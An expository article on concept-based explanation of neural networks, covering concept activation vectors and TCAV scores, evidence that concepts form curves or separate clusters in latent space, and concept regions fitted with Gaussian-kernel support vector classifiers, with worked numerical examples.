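# Explaining neural networks with concepts that span several latent clusters

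## Concepts as directions in a network's latent space

Concept-based explanation uses terms people already know, such as "stripes", "red" or "bearded", to describe how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Most other methods work with pixels or single neurons. The usual technique represents each concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal values, along which the concept should grow stronger. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced this technique in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, mainly for image classifiers. Their running example asks whether stripes matter when a network labels a photograph "zebra".

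A heat map over the pixels shows which parts of one picture the output is sensitive to, but the viewer has to guess whether a bright patch means stripes, legs or grass, and guess again for the next picture. Kim and colleagues wanted a single number for a whole class and a concept chosen by the user.

### Latent points and examples

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. Cutting the chain after a chosen layer splits the network into two parts. The first part, the feature extractor g, turns an input x (such as a photograph) into a list of numbers h = g(x), the activations of that layer. The second part, l, turns h into the network's outputs, so the whole network is f(x) = l(g(x)). A classifier has one output for each class, and l_k(h) is the output for class k. This output may be a probability or the raw score (the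 "logit") that the network converts into a probability in its last step. Kim and colleagues use the logit.

If the chosen layer has d numbers, h is a point in a d-dimensional space. That space is the layer's latent space, and h is the latent point of x. The dimension d is usually very large. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and more than a million for the last layer of some recent models. The user chooses which layer to use, and the method's findings apply only to that layer.

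The user also supplies the concept, using a set of positive examples that show it and a set of negative examples that don't. For "stripes", the positive set might hold photographs of striped objects, and Kim and colleagues use random photographs as the negative set. The user doesn't need to retrain the network, and "striped" need not appear among its class labels or anywhere in its training data. The sets can be small. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, which was enough to identify "arms" as the concept that mattered most for the class "dumbbell".

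### From examples to a vector

A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to the activations of one layer while the network itself stays unchanged. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted probes to ResNet-50 to predict the class of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. The probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, so any separation in earlier layers is a by-product.

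Kim and colleagues replaced the class label with the user's concept. They pass both sets of examples through g and fit a linear classifier to the resulting latent points. The classifier consists of a vector w and a number b such that

w · h + b > 0 for positive examples, and w · h + b < 0 for negative ones.

The points where the expression equals zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent flat surface in a higher-dimensional latent space. The vector w, called the concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points to its positive side. The classifier is usually a linear support vector classifier, which places the hyperplane to maximize the margin between the two sets.

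An even simpler method is to subtract the mean of the negative examples' latent points from the mean of the positive examples' latent points. FastCAV, a version of this by Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the mean of all the points from the positive mean. When the two sets are the same size, this gives half the difference between the group means, which becomes the same vector once rescaled to length one. On average, FastCAV was about 46 times faster than fitting a support vector classifier. For Inception-v3, another image classifier, the time per CAV fell from about 45 seconds to 0.4. Accuracy at distinguishing concept images from random ones stayed within three percentage points of the slower method on all seven networks where both methods finished.

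The classifier's vector and the difference of means can point in different directions. They agree when both groups form round clouds of equal spread, but can differ when the data also vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. A classifier tilts its vector away from such variation because this improves the separation. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Navigating Neural Space* by adding artificial timestamps to photographs of skin lesions. They had each image with and without the timestamp, so they could compute the direction in which the timestamp moved the latent point. The classifier's vector separated the two sets better, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction. The direction that best separates the examples can therefore differ from the one that leads to more of the concept, even where a direction is a good model of the concept.

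### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

A CAV by itself shows only that the layer's activations carry information about the concept. To connect the concept to the output, Kim and colleagues measure how the class output changes when the latent point moves a tiny step along the CAV:

S(x) = w · ∇l_k(g(x)).

Here ∇l_k(g(x)) is the gradient of the class output at the latent point of x. It is a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the output changes as one latent coordinate increases. Its dot product with the CAV is the output's rate of change in the CAV's direction.

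In a toy latent space with two dimensions, the CAV for stripes might be w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. For one zebra photograph, the gradient of the "zebra" output might be (1.5, −0.5). The sensitivity is then S(x) = 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so moving the latent point 0.1 along the stripes direction would raise the zebra output by about 0.05. Because the sensitivity is positive, stripes count in favour of "zebra" for this photograph.

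The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") extends this to a class by measuring the share of the class's examples whose sensitivity is above zero. Suppose ten zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.9, 0.1, −0.2, 0.4, 0.7, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Eight are positive, so the score is 0.8. Only the signs matter, so changing the 0.1 to 10 would leave the score at 0.8. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret scores near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral and near 0 as mostly negative.

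Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random sets, so a CAV can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, against fresh batches of random images, and keep the concept only if the resulting scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted", which had scored high for the class "zebra".

They also ran a test in which the right answer was approximately known. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed roughly how much it relied on the picture rather than the caption. The TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. For cucumbers, both the accuracy and the score of the picture concept rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people who looked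 at heat maps from two of the networks identified the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment is small and uses very clean concepts, but it shows that a single direction can be enough to represent a concept.

### What the method assumes

Two assumptions sit underneath all this, and people often run them together.

The first assumption is that one hyperplane separates the positive latent points from the negative ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, call this the method's crucial assumption. In a space of 100,000 dimensions, some hyperplane can almost always split 60 positive and 60 negative points, whatever their labels, because there are so many more dimensions than points. Perfect separation of the examples used for fitting is therefore almost no evidence for the assumption, and Alain and Bengio warn against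 probes that overfit in this way. A meaningful test needs held-out accuracy, which is accuracy on examples not used to fit the classifier. Kim and colleagues report this accuracy for each layer. It is high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, and it rises towards the later layers for objects and people.

The second assumption is that the same direction means "more of the concept" everywhere in the space. In the sensitivity formula, the gradient varies between photographs but w is fixed, so a small step along w must mean "slightly stripier" whether it starts from a zebra, a sofa or a barcode. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the condition for language models is that the projection of the latent point onto the direction rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property.

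The first assumption can hold while the second fails. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that separable classes do not guarantee a consistent direction. For example, in a two-dimensional latent space, all striped images could lie above a horizontal line and all plain ones below it, with the stripes getting bolder from left to right. The line would separate the two sets perfectly, and its CAV would point straight up. But moving up from a faintly striped image would not make its stripes bolder, so the CAV would not track the strength of the concept.

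### Why the vector stays popular

Researchers have practical reasons to accept these assumptions. A few dozen examples are enough to fit a CAV, although Schmalwasser and colleagues advise at least 60 per concept, and the fit takes seconds or minutes. The result is a single vector, which researchers can use to sort images. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by how closely their latent points align with a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the example photographs. *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field by Schwalbe (2022), lists further advantages, such as being able to compare concepts by the angle between their vectors.

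One can also add the vector to the activations and observe how the network's behavior changes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does this with 500 concepts in a language model. It computes the vector for each concept word by taking the activations for a prompt about that word and subtracting the average over 100 unrelated words. Most of the experiments add four times this vector at one layer while the model is running. There is no comparably simple intervention for a concept without a direction.

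Linear methods are still heavily used. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies CAVs to automatic graders of spoken language, *ConEx* (2026) builds heat maps from differences of means, and *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) looks for biological concepts as directions in networks that recognise individual animals. Some current work tries to repair CAVs, because their scores can shift when the examples change (*ICON decomposition*, 2026). The wider idea that networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 11 new papers using the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

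These assumptions are popular, but the same survey collects cases where they fail. For instance, some language models place the days of the week around a circle. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether the hypothesis holds depends on the model, layer, feature and dataset. Their most instructive case is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy at one layer. The network therefore has a direction for whether a stone belongs to the current player but not for whether it is black or white, although both descriptions are equally natural to a human player.

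Users usually choose a concept, such as white stones, stripes or a medical sign, because it matters to people, and the network may not represent it as a single direction in latent space. A poor linear fit may mean that the layer carries no information about the concept, or that the information is there in a form that a linear classifier can't separate. To allow for the second possibility, Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region of latent space. This approach has to specify how to define that region and what to do about the sensitivity and the TCAV score, which both require a vector.

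## Why one concept can form several clusters

Training teaches a classifier to separate its classes, but a user's concept may apply to several of them. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a network that labels photographs as tiger, zebra, lion or cow. For the concept "stripes", tigers and zebras are the positive examples, and lions and cows are the negative ones. The network has to tell the four species apart, but its training doesn't require it to place tigers and zebras on one side of a hyperplane and lions and cows on the other.

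### Four animals in a plane

Suppose the last hidden layer has only two dimensions, and the photographs of each species land close to one point:

tiger (1, 1), zebra (−1, −1), lion (1, −1), cow (−1, 1).

The first coordinate might distinguish big cats from hoofed animals. The second might reflect the background, because zebras and lions live on the savannah while tigers and cows mostly don't.

A linear output layer can classify every species correctly. For example, it can score each class by the dot product of the latent point and that class's corner of the square. A tiger at (1, 1) scores 2 for "tiger", −2 for "zebra" and 0 for "lion" and "cow". The other corners give the same pattern, so the correct species always gets the highest score.

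A line that separates striped from unstriped animals would need a vector (w₁, w₂) and a number b such that

tiger: w₁ + w₂ + b > 0
zebra: −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0
lion: w₁ − w₂ + b < 0
cow: −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the first two inequalities gives 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives 2b < 0, so no such line exists. A line can classify at most three of the four species correctly.

The difference of means fails too. The midpoint of tiger and zebra is (0, 0), and so is the midpoint of lion and cow, so the CAV is the zero vector and has no direction. With real photographs the groups would be slightly uneven, and the difference would be a tiny vector that depends on which photographs the user picked. If it were rescaled to length one, the user could no longer see how small it was.

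The example relies on the layer being so narrow. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes what happens in the last hidden layer when training continues for long enough. The latent points of each class shrink towards a single point, and these class points spread out until they are equally far apart. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) notes that this arrangement needs at least as many dimensions as there are classes, minus one, so four equidistant points don't fit in a plane.

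With a third dimension, the four animals can be at the corners of a regular tetrahedron: tiger (1, 1, 1), zebra (−1, −1, 1), lion (1, −1, −1) and cow (−1, 1, −1). The third coordinate is positive for striped animals and negative for the others, so a plane separates the two groups. In a fully collapsed layer of this kind, a hyperplane can separate any group of classes from the rest. The stripes argument is therefore weak for the last layer of a classifier with few classes and many dimensions. It is stronger for earlier layers, for concepts that vary within a class, and for language models, which have tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) but far fewer dimensions.

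Stripes still occupy two clusters in the tetrahedron, yet they are linearly separable. A linear classifier fails on a concept with several clusters only when the clusters are arranged as they are in the square.

### Concept smoothness

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace linear separability with a weaker condition, concept smoothness, which they adapt from research on learning with few labels. It supposes that the latent space H splits into a concept region Hᶜ and a remainder H⁻. If P and N are the sets of positive and negative examples, then

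|g(P) ∩ Hᶜ| ≫ |g(N) ∩ Hᶜ| and |g(N) ∩ H⁻| ≫ |g(P) ∩ H⁻|.

The region Hᶜ contains far more positive examples than negative ones, and the remainder, H⁻, contains far more negative ones. Two points that lie close together in a dense part of the space must both be in Hᶜ or both in H⁻. The boundary can therefore have any shape, as long as it runs through places where latent points are rare. For the four animals, Hᶜ could be the two quadrants where a point's coordinates have the same sign. The boundary then consists of the two axes, which don't pass through any of the four clusters.

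Linear separability is the special case where Hᶜ is everything on one side of a hyperplane. Crabbé and van der Schaar treat this as trivial, but strictly the claim holds only if there is also a gap between the two sides. Suppose the concept is "bright" and the photographs vary evenly from dark to light. A hyperplane might separate bright from dark perfectly, but two nearly identical photographs at the boundary would fall on opposite sides.

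The definition also leaves "close", "dense" and "≫" unspecified. Unless the region's complexity is limited, a set of tiny balls, one around each positive example, would satisfy the definition for almost any labels. The kernel introduced in the next section sets a distance scale, but we can only check whether the region captures the concept by testing it on held-out examples.

### How often a hyperplane succeeds by chance

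Hyperplanes can also fit arbitrary labels, and in 1965 Thomas Cover worked out exactly how often. His counting theorem concerns N points in d dimensions in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on as far as the dimension allows. There are 2ᴺ ways to label the points as positive or negative, and hyperplanes can produce

L(N, d) = 2 × [1 + (N−1 choose 1) + (N−1 choose 2) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

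of them. The proof adds one point at a time. Any labelling of the old points that a hyperplane can produce extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if such a hyperplane can pass through the new point, since a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1).

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. In the square of animals, the two missing labellings are "striped" and its reverse.

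Hyperplanes can produce every labelling of N points in general position in d dimensions when N is at most d + 1. At N = 2(d + 1) they can produce half, and beyond that the share falls quickly. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, so a hyperplane can split 400 points in general position however the user labels them, even at random. In five dimensions, hyperplanes can produce half the labellings of 12 points, about 3% for 20 points, and fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ for 400 points. The five-dimensional count also applies if the 400 points fill only a five-dimensional slice of a wider layer.

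Even the four animals would become separable in a wide layer. Suppose their square sits in a 2,048-dimensional layer, with small random variation in the other 2,046 dimensions. A hyperplane could separate 400 photographs perfectly by fitting chance patterns in that variation. New photographs would not share those patterns, so held-out accuracy could not exceed about 75%, the best a line can do in the plane of the square, and might be close to 50%.

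### Four possible shapes

A concept might correspond to one direction, where the position along it gives the amount of the concept. It might need a linear subspace of several dimensions, as a location needs both latitude and longitude. Its latent points might lie on a curved manifold, such as a circle, or form several clusters with few points between them. These descriptions overlap, because a circle lies in a plane and clusters can sit around a circle.

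Truth is a common example of a concept represented by a direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) finds that this direction depends heavily on the layer. It emerges in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and simple instructions to judge correctness also change it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), separate probes for "true" and "false" gave directions that were not opposites, though they would be if truth were a single axis. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they fill, was 1.93 for the better probe, compared with 1 for a single axis, so truth may need two dimensions.

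*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer evidence for a two-dimensional subspace in a small network trained to give the compass direction between pairs of US cities. Linear probes predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Keeping only the subspace that held the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that subspace lowered it to 22%.

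### Circles and other curves

The days of the week are the best-studied curve. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each latent point from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions and looked for irreducible features, which no rotation can split into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A feature for location might split into latitude and longitude, which are independent, and a feature for dog breeds might split into separate breeds, which are never active together. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century formed circles in calendar order. Their groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively among 1,000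 on a combined score for irreducibility.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the latent point to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the layer with its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

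Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found more curves in Llama 3.1 8B, including for age and temperature. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. The model's output changed smoothly as a latent point was moved gradually from the average for one value to the average for another. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes curved representations of the counts a language model uses to decide where to break a line. The curvature keeps different counts distinguishable without using many dimensions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which studies predictions about numbers, concludes that purely linear representations are often an inadequate description.

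### Evidence for separate clusters

Researchers usually draw the weekday circle by fitting a curve through the seven weekday averages, so the arcs between days are interpolated. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether those arcs reflect anything in the model by moving a latent point around the circle at constant speed in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between.

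Time of day could have filled the gaps, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" shifts a day's latent point towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this effect, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the point halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move off the ring, in the direction that distinguishes late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt left the day uncertain, the latent point moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring.

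These results suggest that weekdays form seven clusters rather than a continuous circle, at least in the earlier layers. Changes were smoother when the researchers intervened at layer 28, close to the output, and they use this to explain an earlier report of smooth behaviour. Weekdays are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour or temperature could behave differently.

The clusters' arrangement affects which concepts a linear classifier can separate. Within the plane of the circle, a line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours. No line in that plane can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, although a linear classifier that also uses the layer's other dimensions might.

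Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, trained image classifiers on 13 broad classes, each containing four narrower classes that the networks never received as labels. When the broad classes followed a natural hierarchy, clustering the latent points recovered the narrower classes only weakly. Recovery improved substantially when they shuffled the classes so that each broad class combined unrelated things. They suggest that learning separate features for each part may be the simplest way to classify such a mixture. This supports the idea that concepts whose examples have little in common are more likely to form several clusters.

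Nguyen and Kornblith also describe a medical case in which other researchers clustered chest X-rays labelled as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). One large cluster consisted of patients who already had a chest drain, the treatment for the condition. Separate clusters can even persist after neural collapse. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) merged pairs of classes in a small image dataset, trained extensively, and still recovered the original classes by clustering. One reason for caution is that repeated training runs in Nguyen and Kornblith's experiments grouped individual images very differently, although the clusters matched the true classes about equally well.

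Some concepts do form one compact cluster. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) found in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that object concepts in the image generator Stable Diffusion occupy coherent regions, which overlap with the regions of similar objects. About 81% of the latent points for "horse" lay near a point for a related animal such as a donkey or mare, while only 27% of those for "castle" lay near a point for a similar building. Object names are close to what a generator learns from captions, just as collapsed clusters correspond to a classifier's own labels. An attribute shared by many kinds of object, such as stripes, is less likely to form one compact cluster.

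In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared several shapes on six concepts, including animals, countries and days, in four language models. They sampled points from each fitted shape, inserted them into the model and checked whether the resulting text covered the concept. Flat subspaces placed at the average of the concept's examples worked more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin. Most of this advantage came from the placement rather than the choice of axes. Curved manifolds were competitive for concepts with ordered values, but no method consistently beat asking for the concept in the prompt.

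Placement matters, which suggests that a description of a concept needs to include where it sits in latent space as well as how it varies. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) captures both by modelling latent space as many regions, each with its own centre and a few local directions.

### The case for linear representation

Prieto and colleagues write the linear representation hypothesis as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρₘ(x)wₘ,

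where ρⱼ(x) is the strength of property j in the input and wⱼ is a fixed direction. There may be more properties than dimensions, in which case the directions can't all be perpendicular.

One defence is that networks need this structure to handle new combinations of familiar concepts. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers linear classifiers that learn from some combinations and must recognise all the others. It also requires the predicted probabilities to stay the same when the classifiers are trained on a different valid set of combinations. For concepts with two values each, it proves that the latent point must be a sum of one part per concept, and that changes in different concepts must move the point in directions at right angles to each other. The image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO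 partly have this structure, and those with more of it generalise better to new combinations.

The square of animals breaks this rule for stripes. Going from lion to tiger adds (0, 2), while going from cow to zebra adds (0, −2), so a stripes direction learned from cats would point the wrong way for hoofed animals. The proof covers only concepts that a linear classifier has to recognise in every combination, so it doesn't apply to the four-animal network, which never has to recognise stripes.

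Another defence is that correlated linear features can produce curves and clusters. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, giving each word its own direction. The directions for the months formed a circle because January appears more often with December and February than with August. A linear decoder could still recover the individual months, with an R² of 0.98. Related words also formed clusters, especially when the network had to compress heavily. But networks trained on modular addition form circles even when their inputs are uncorrelated, because these networks calculate with sines and cosines.

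In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a language model's latent point is linear. A point on a straight ray from the origin lies along the ray's direction, while a point on a circle around the origin is perpendicular to the circle's local direction. Projecting a latent point onto the local directions of the data therefore tends to keep its linear parts and remove its curved ones. In three language models, the linear parts carried most of the interpretable content, except in some tasks with known curved geometry. However, the tool used to measure this content is itself a linear map, so it may favour linear parts.

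The square of animals is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. Each latent point is the sum of a "big cat" value times (1, 0) and a "background" value times (0, 1), so both properties have a direction. Stripes correspond to the two values having the same sign, which no single direction can express. A network can therefore represent its own features linearly even when a concept that matters to the user combines those features in a way that needs a curved or broken boundary.

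## Fitting a concept region with kernels and a margin

To fit a region, we need to settle what concept smoothness leaves open, namely what counts as "close" and "dense". Crabbé and van der Schaar do this with a kernel, a function κ(h, h′) that gives two latent points a similarity score. They mostly use the Gaussian kernel,

κ(h, h′) = exp(−γd²),

where d is the distance between h and h′ and γ is a positive number. The score is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With γ = 0.5, it is 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.0003 at distance 4. A larger γ gives a narrower kernel, whose similarity fades over a shorter distance. Notation varies: Crabbé and van der Schaar write the exponent as −(γd)², so 0.5 here corresponds to about 0.71 in their formula.

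### Concept density

The average similarity between a point h and the positive examples measures how densely those examples surround it. Subtracting the average similarity to the negative examples gives the concept density:

ρ(h) = (average of κ(h, g(x)) over x in P) − (average of κ(h, g(x)) over x in N).

The density at h is positive if the positive examples are denser there than the negative ones, and negative if they are less dense. It is close to zero if the two groups balance there or if h is far from all the examples.

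Take one photograph of each of the four animals from the previous section, at tiger (1, 1), zebra (−1, −1), lion (1, −1) and cow (−1, 1), and let γ = 0.5. The tiger's squared distance is 0 to itself, 8 to the zebra, and 4 to both the lion and the cow. The similarities are therefore 1, 0.018, 0.135 and 0.135, and the density at the tiger is

ρ(tiger) = (1 + 0.018)/2 − (0.135 + 0.135)/2 = 0.509 − 0.135 = 0.374.

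By symmetry, the density is also 0.374 at the zebra, and −0.374 at the lion and the cow. At the origin, all four similarities are 0.368 and the density is 0.

For any point (u, v) in the plane, the four terms combine into

ρ(u, v) = 2 exp(−(u² + v² + 2)/2) sinh(u) sinh(v),

where sinh(u) = (eᵘ − e⁻ᵘ)/2 has the same sign as u. The exponential factor is always positive, so the density is positive exactly where u and v have the same sign. These are the two quadrants that contain the tiger and the zebra.

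A classifier that takes the sign of this density is a Parzen window classifier, named after the statistician Emanuel Parzen. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, explain when this is a sensible rule. If the kernel integrates to one, each average estimates the probability density of its group. Choosing the group with the higher density is then the best decision, provided the estimates are good and the two groups are equally common. (The Gaussian kernel needs a constant factor to integrate to one, but this doesn't affect the sign.)

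Crabbé and van der Schaar use equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but a concept may be rare in real data. Suppose 5% of photographs show stripes, and the positive examples are twice as dense as the negative ones at some point. The point lies inside the region, but only about 10% of the photographs there would have stripes. The region covers the points where positive examples outnumber negative ones in a balanced sample, and it can be larger than the area where the concept is more likely than not.

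### A boundary with a margin

Evaluating the density at a new point requires computing that point's similarity to every example. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore define the concept region with a support vector classifier (SVC), which usually needs only some of the examples.

The linear version is easiest to explain first. Let yᵢ be +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and give each latent point the score

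s(h) = w · h + b.

The boundary is the hyperplane where the score is zero, and a point's distance from it is |s(h)|/|w|, where |w| is the length of w. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so we can fix the scale so that the nearest examples on each side score +1 and −1. The empty strip between them, called the margin, then has width 2/|w|. To make it as wide as possible, the SVC minimizes ½|w|² while requiring yᵢs(hᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example.

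This is the hard-margin version, which has no solution if a hyperplane can't separate the examples. A single mislabelled photograph can be enough to cause that. The soft-margin version gives each example a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 and minimizes

½|w|² + C(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ), subject to yᵢs(hᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

An example with a slack of 0.3 is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the margin, and one with a slack above 1 is on the wrong side. The error penalty C determines how heavily slack is penalized. According to scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, the guide to the software that Crabbé and van der Schaar use, a low C makes the boundary smooth, while a high C pushes the fit toward classifying every training example correctly.

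### The kernel trick

Slack can't make a line separate the four animals, but giving each latent point extra coordinates can make them separable. For example, the map

Φ(u, v) = (u², √2·uv, v²)

sends the tiger and the zebra to (1, √2, 1), and the lion and the cow to (1, −√2, 1). The plane where the middle coordinate is zero now separates the striped animals from the others. In the original plane, this boundary consists of the two axes.

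Extra coordinates quickly become expensive. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, the squares and products of pairs already require about 2.1 million coordinates. But the SVC only ever uses dot products between points, and for this map

Φ(h) · Φ(h′) = (h · h′)².

Computing the right-hand side takes one dot product in the original space and one multiplication. The kernel trick replaces the dot product between mapped points with a kernel, which avoids computing Φ. It works for any positive definite kernel. *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) defines a kernel as positive definite if the matrix of similarities between any finite set of points is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Positive semidefinite means that the sum of cᵢcⱼκ(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs is at least zero for any real numbers c₁, c₂, ….

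The Gaussian kernel meets this condition, and its feature space (the space that Φ maps into) has infinitely many dimensions. Keerthi and Lin, in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, note that a hyperplane in this space can separate the two groups whenever all the examples are at different points. This is true for every labelling, including a random one. A perfect fit to the training examples is therefore almost no evidence for a concept, as with hyperplanes in very wide layers.

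The Parzen window classifier is also linear in the feature space. Hofmann and colleagues show that, after Φ maps the examples, its vector is the mean of the positive ones minus the mean of the negative ones. This is the difference-of-means CAV, computed in feature space. Assigning each point to the nearer mean would also require an offset of half the difference between the means' squared lengths. The concept density omits this offset, which is zero for the four animals. The SVC's vector is usually rather different from the difference of means, as it can be for linear CAVs.

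### Solving for the weights

In feature space, the best w is always a weighted sum of the examples. A part of w perpendicular to all of them would make w longer without changing any example's score. We can therefore write w as the sum of αᵢyᵢΦ(hᵢ), with one weight αᵢ ≥ 0 per example, and find the weights by solving what is known as the dual problem:

maximize Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼκ(hᵢ, hⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

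The last condition makes the total weight of the positive examples equal that of the negative ones. With a hard margin, the upper limit C disappears. A new point's score is

s(h) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢκ(hᵢ, h) + b,

and the concept region Hᶜ is the set of points whose score is positive.

For the four animals, symmetry does most of the work. A quarter turn of the square swaps the striped animals with the others, but leaves the dual problem unchanged. The problem has only one solution, so all four weights must be equal. Calling this weight α, each animal contributes α²(1 + 0.0183 − 2 × 0.1353) = 0.7476α² to the double sum, and the quantity to maximize is

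4α − ½ × 4 × 0.7476α² = 4α − 1.4953α².

The maximum is at α = 1/0.7476 = 1.338. The bias b is 0, again by symmetry, and every animal's score is exactly +1 or −1.

With C = 1, the weights can't reach 1.338. The objective is still rising at α = 1, so all four weights stop there. The animals now score ±0.748, and each has a slack of 0.252. Any bias between −0.252 and 0.252 gives the same total slack, and the symmetric choice is 0.

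In both cases the score is 2α times the concept density, so the SVC and the Parzen window classifier give the same region. More generally, if the two groups are the same size and C is small enough, every weight reaches the limit, and the SVC's score is a multiple of the density plus a bias. With a larger C, the weights can become unequal and the two regions can differ.

### Support vectors and the cost of evaluation

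Suppose the user adds a second tiger at (1.2, 1.2) to the hard-margin example. The existing classifier gives it a score of 1.06, which is above 1, so the new example gets a weight of zero and the classifier stays the same. A tiger at (0.8, 0.8) would score only 0.82, so the classifier would have to change, and the new example would get a positive weight. Examples with positive weights are called support vectors.

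Support vectors are the examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. In feature space, they are the examples nearest the boundary or beyond it, but with a Gaussian kernel they needn't be the nearest in latent space. A tiger at (3, 3) is much farther from the axes than the others, but it would score only 0.02 because it has little similarity to any existing example, so it would become a support vector too.

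The other examples drop out of the sum, so the SVC takes less computation to evaluate. With 200 examples per side, the density requires computing 400 similarities for each new point. If only 60 of the examples are support vectors, the SVC requires 60. For this reason, Crabbé and van der Schaar describe the SVC as a sparse version of the Parzen window classifier. The saving depends on the data, and for the original four animals it is zero. Fitting the classifier also takes computation, which grows between the square and the cube of the number of examples, according to scikit-learn's documentation. But fitting happens only once per concept.

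The support vectors aren't a good substitute for all the examples when the size of the density matters as well as its sign. Crabbé and van der Schaar first used only the support vectors to compute which parts of an input contribute to a concept, and the importance scores often vanished. They suggest this happened because the Gaussian kernel decays quickly, so an input far from every support vector has almost no density or gradient. They went back to the full density and limited the computation by using at most 250 examples per side.

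### Fitting a region in practice

The fitting procedure has few steps:

1. Choose a layer and a kernel, and collect equally many positive and negative examples.
2. Pass the examples through g and store their latent points.
3. Label the points 1 or 0 and fit an SVC to them.
4. Check its accuracy on held-out examples.

A new input x is in the concept region if the SVC gives g(x) the label 1.

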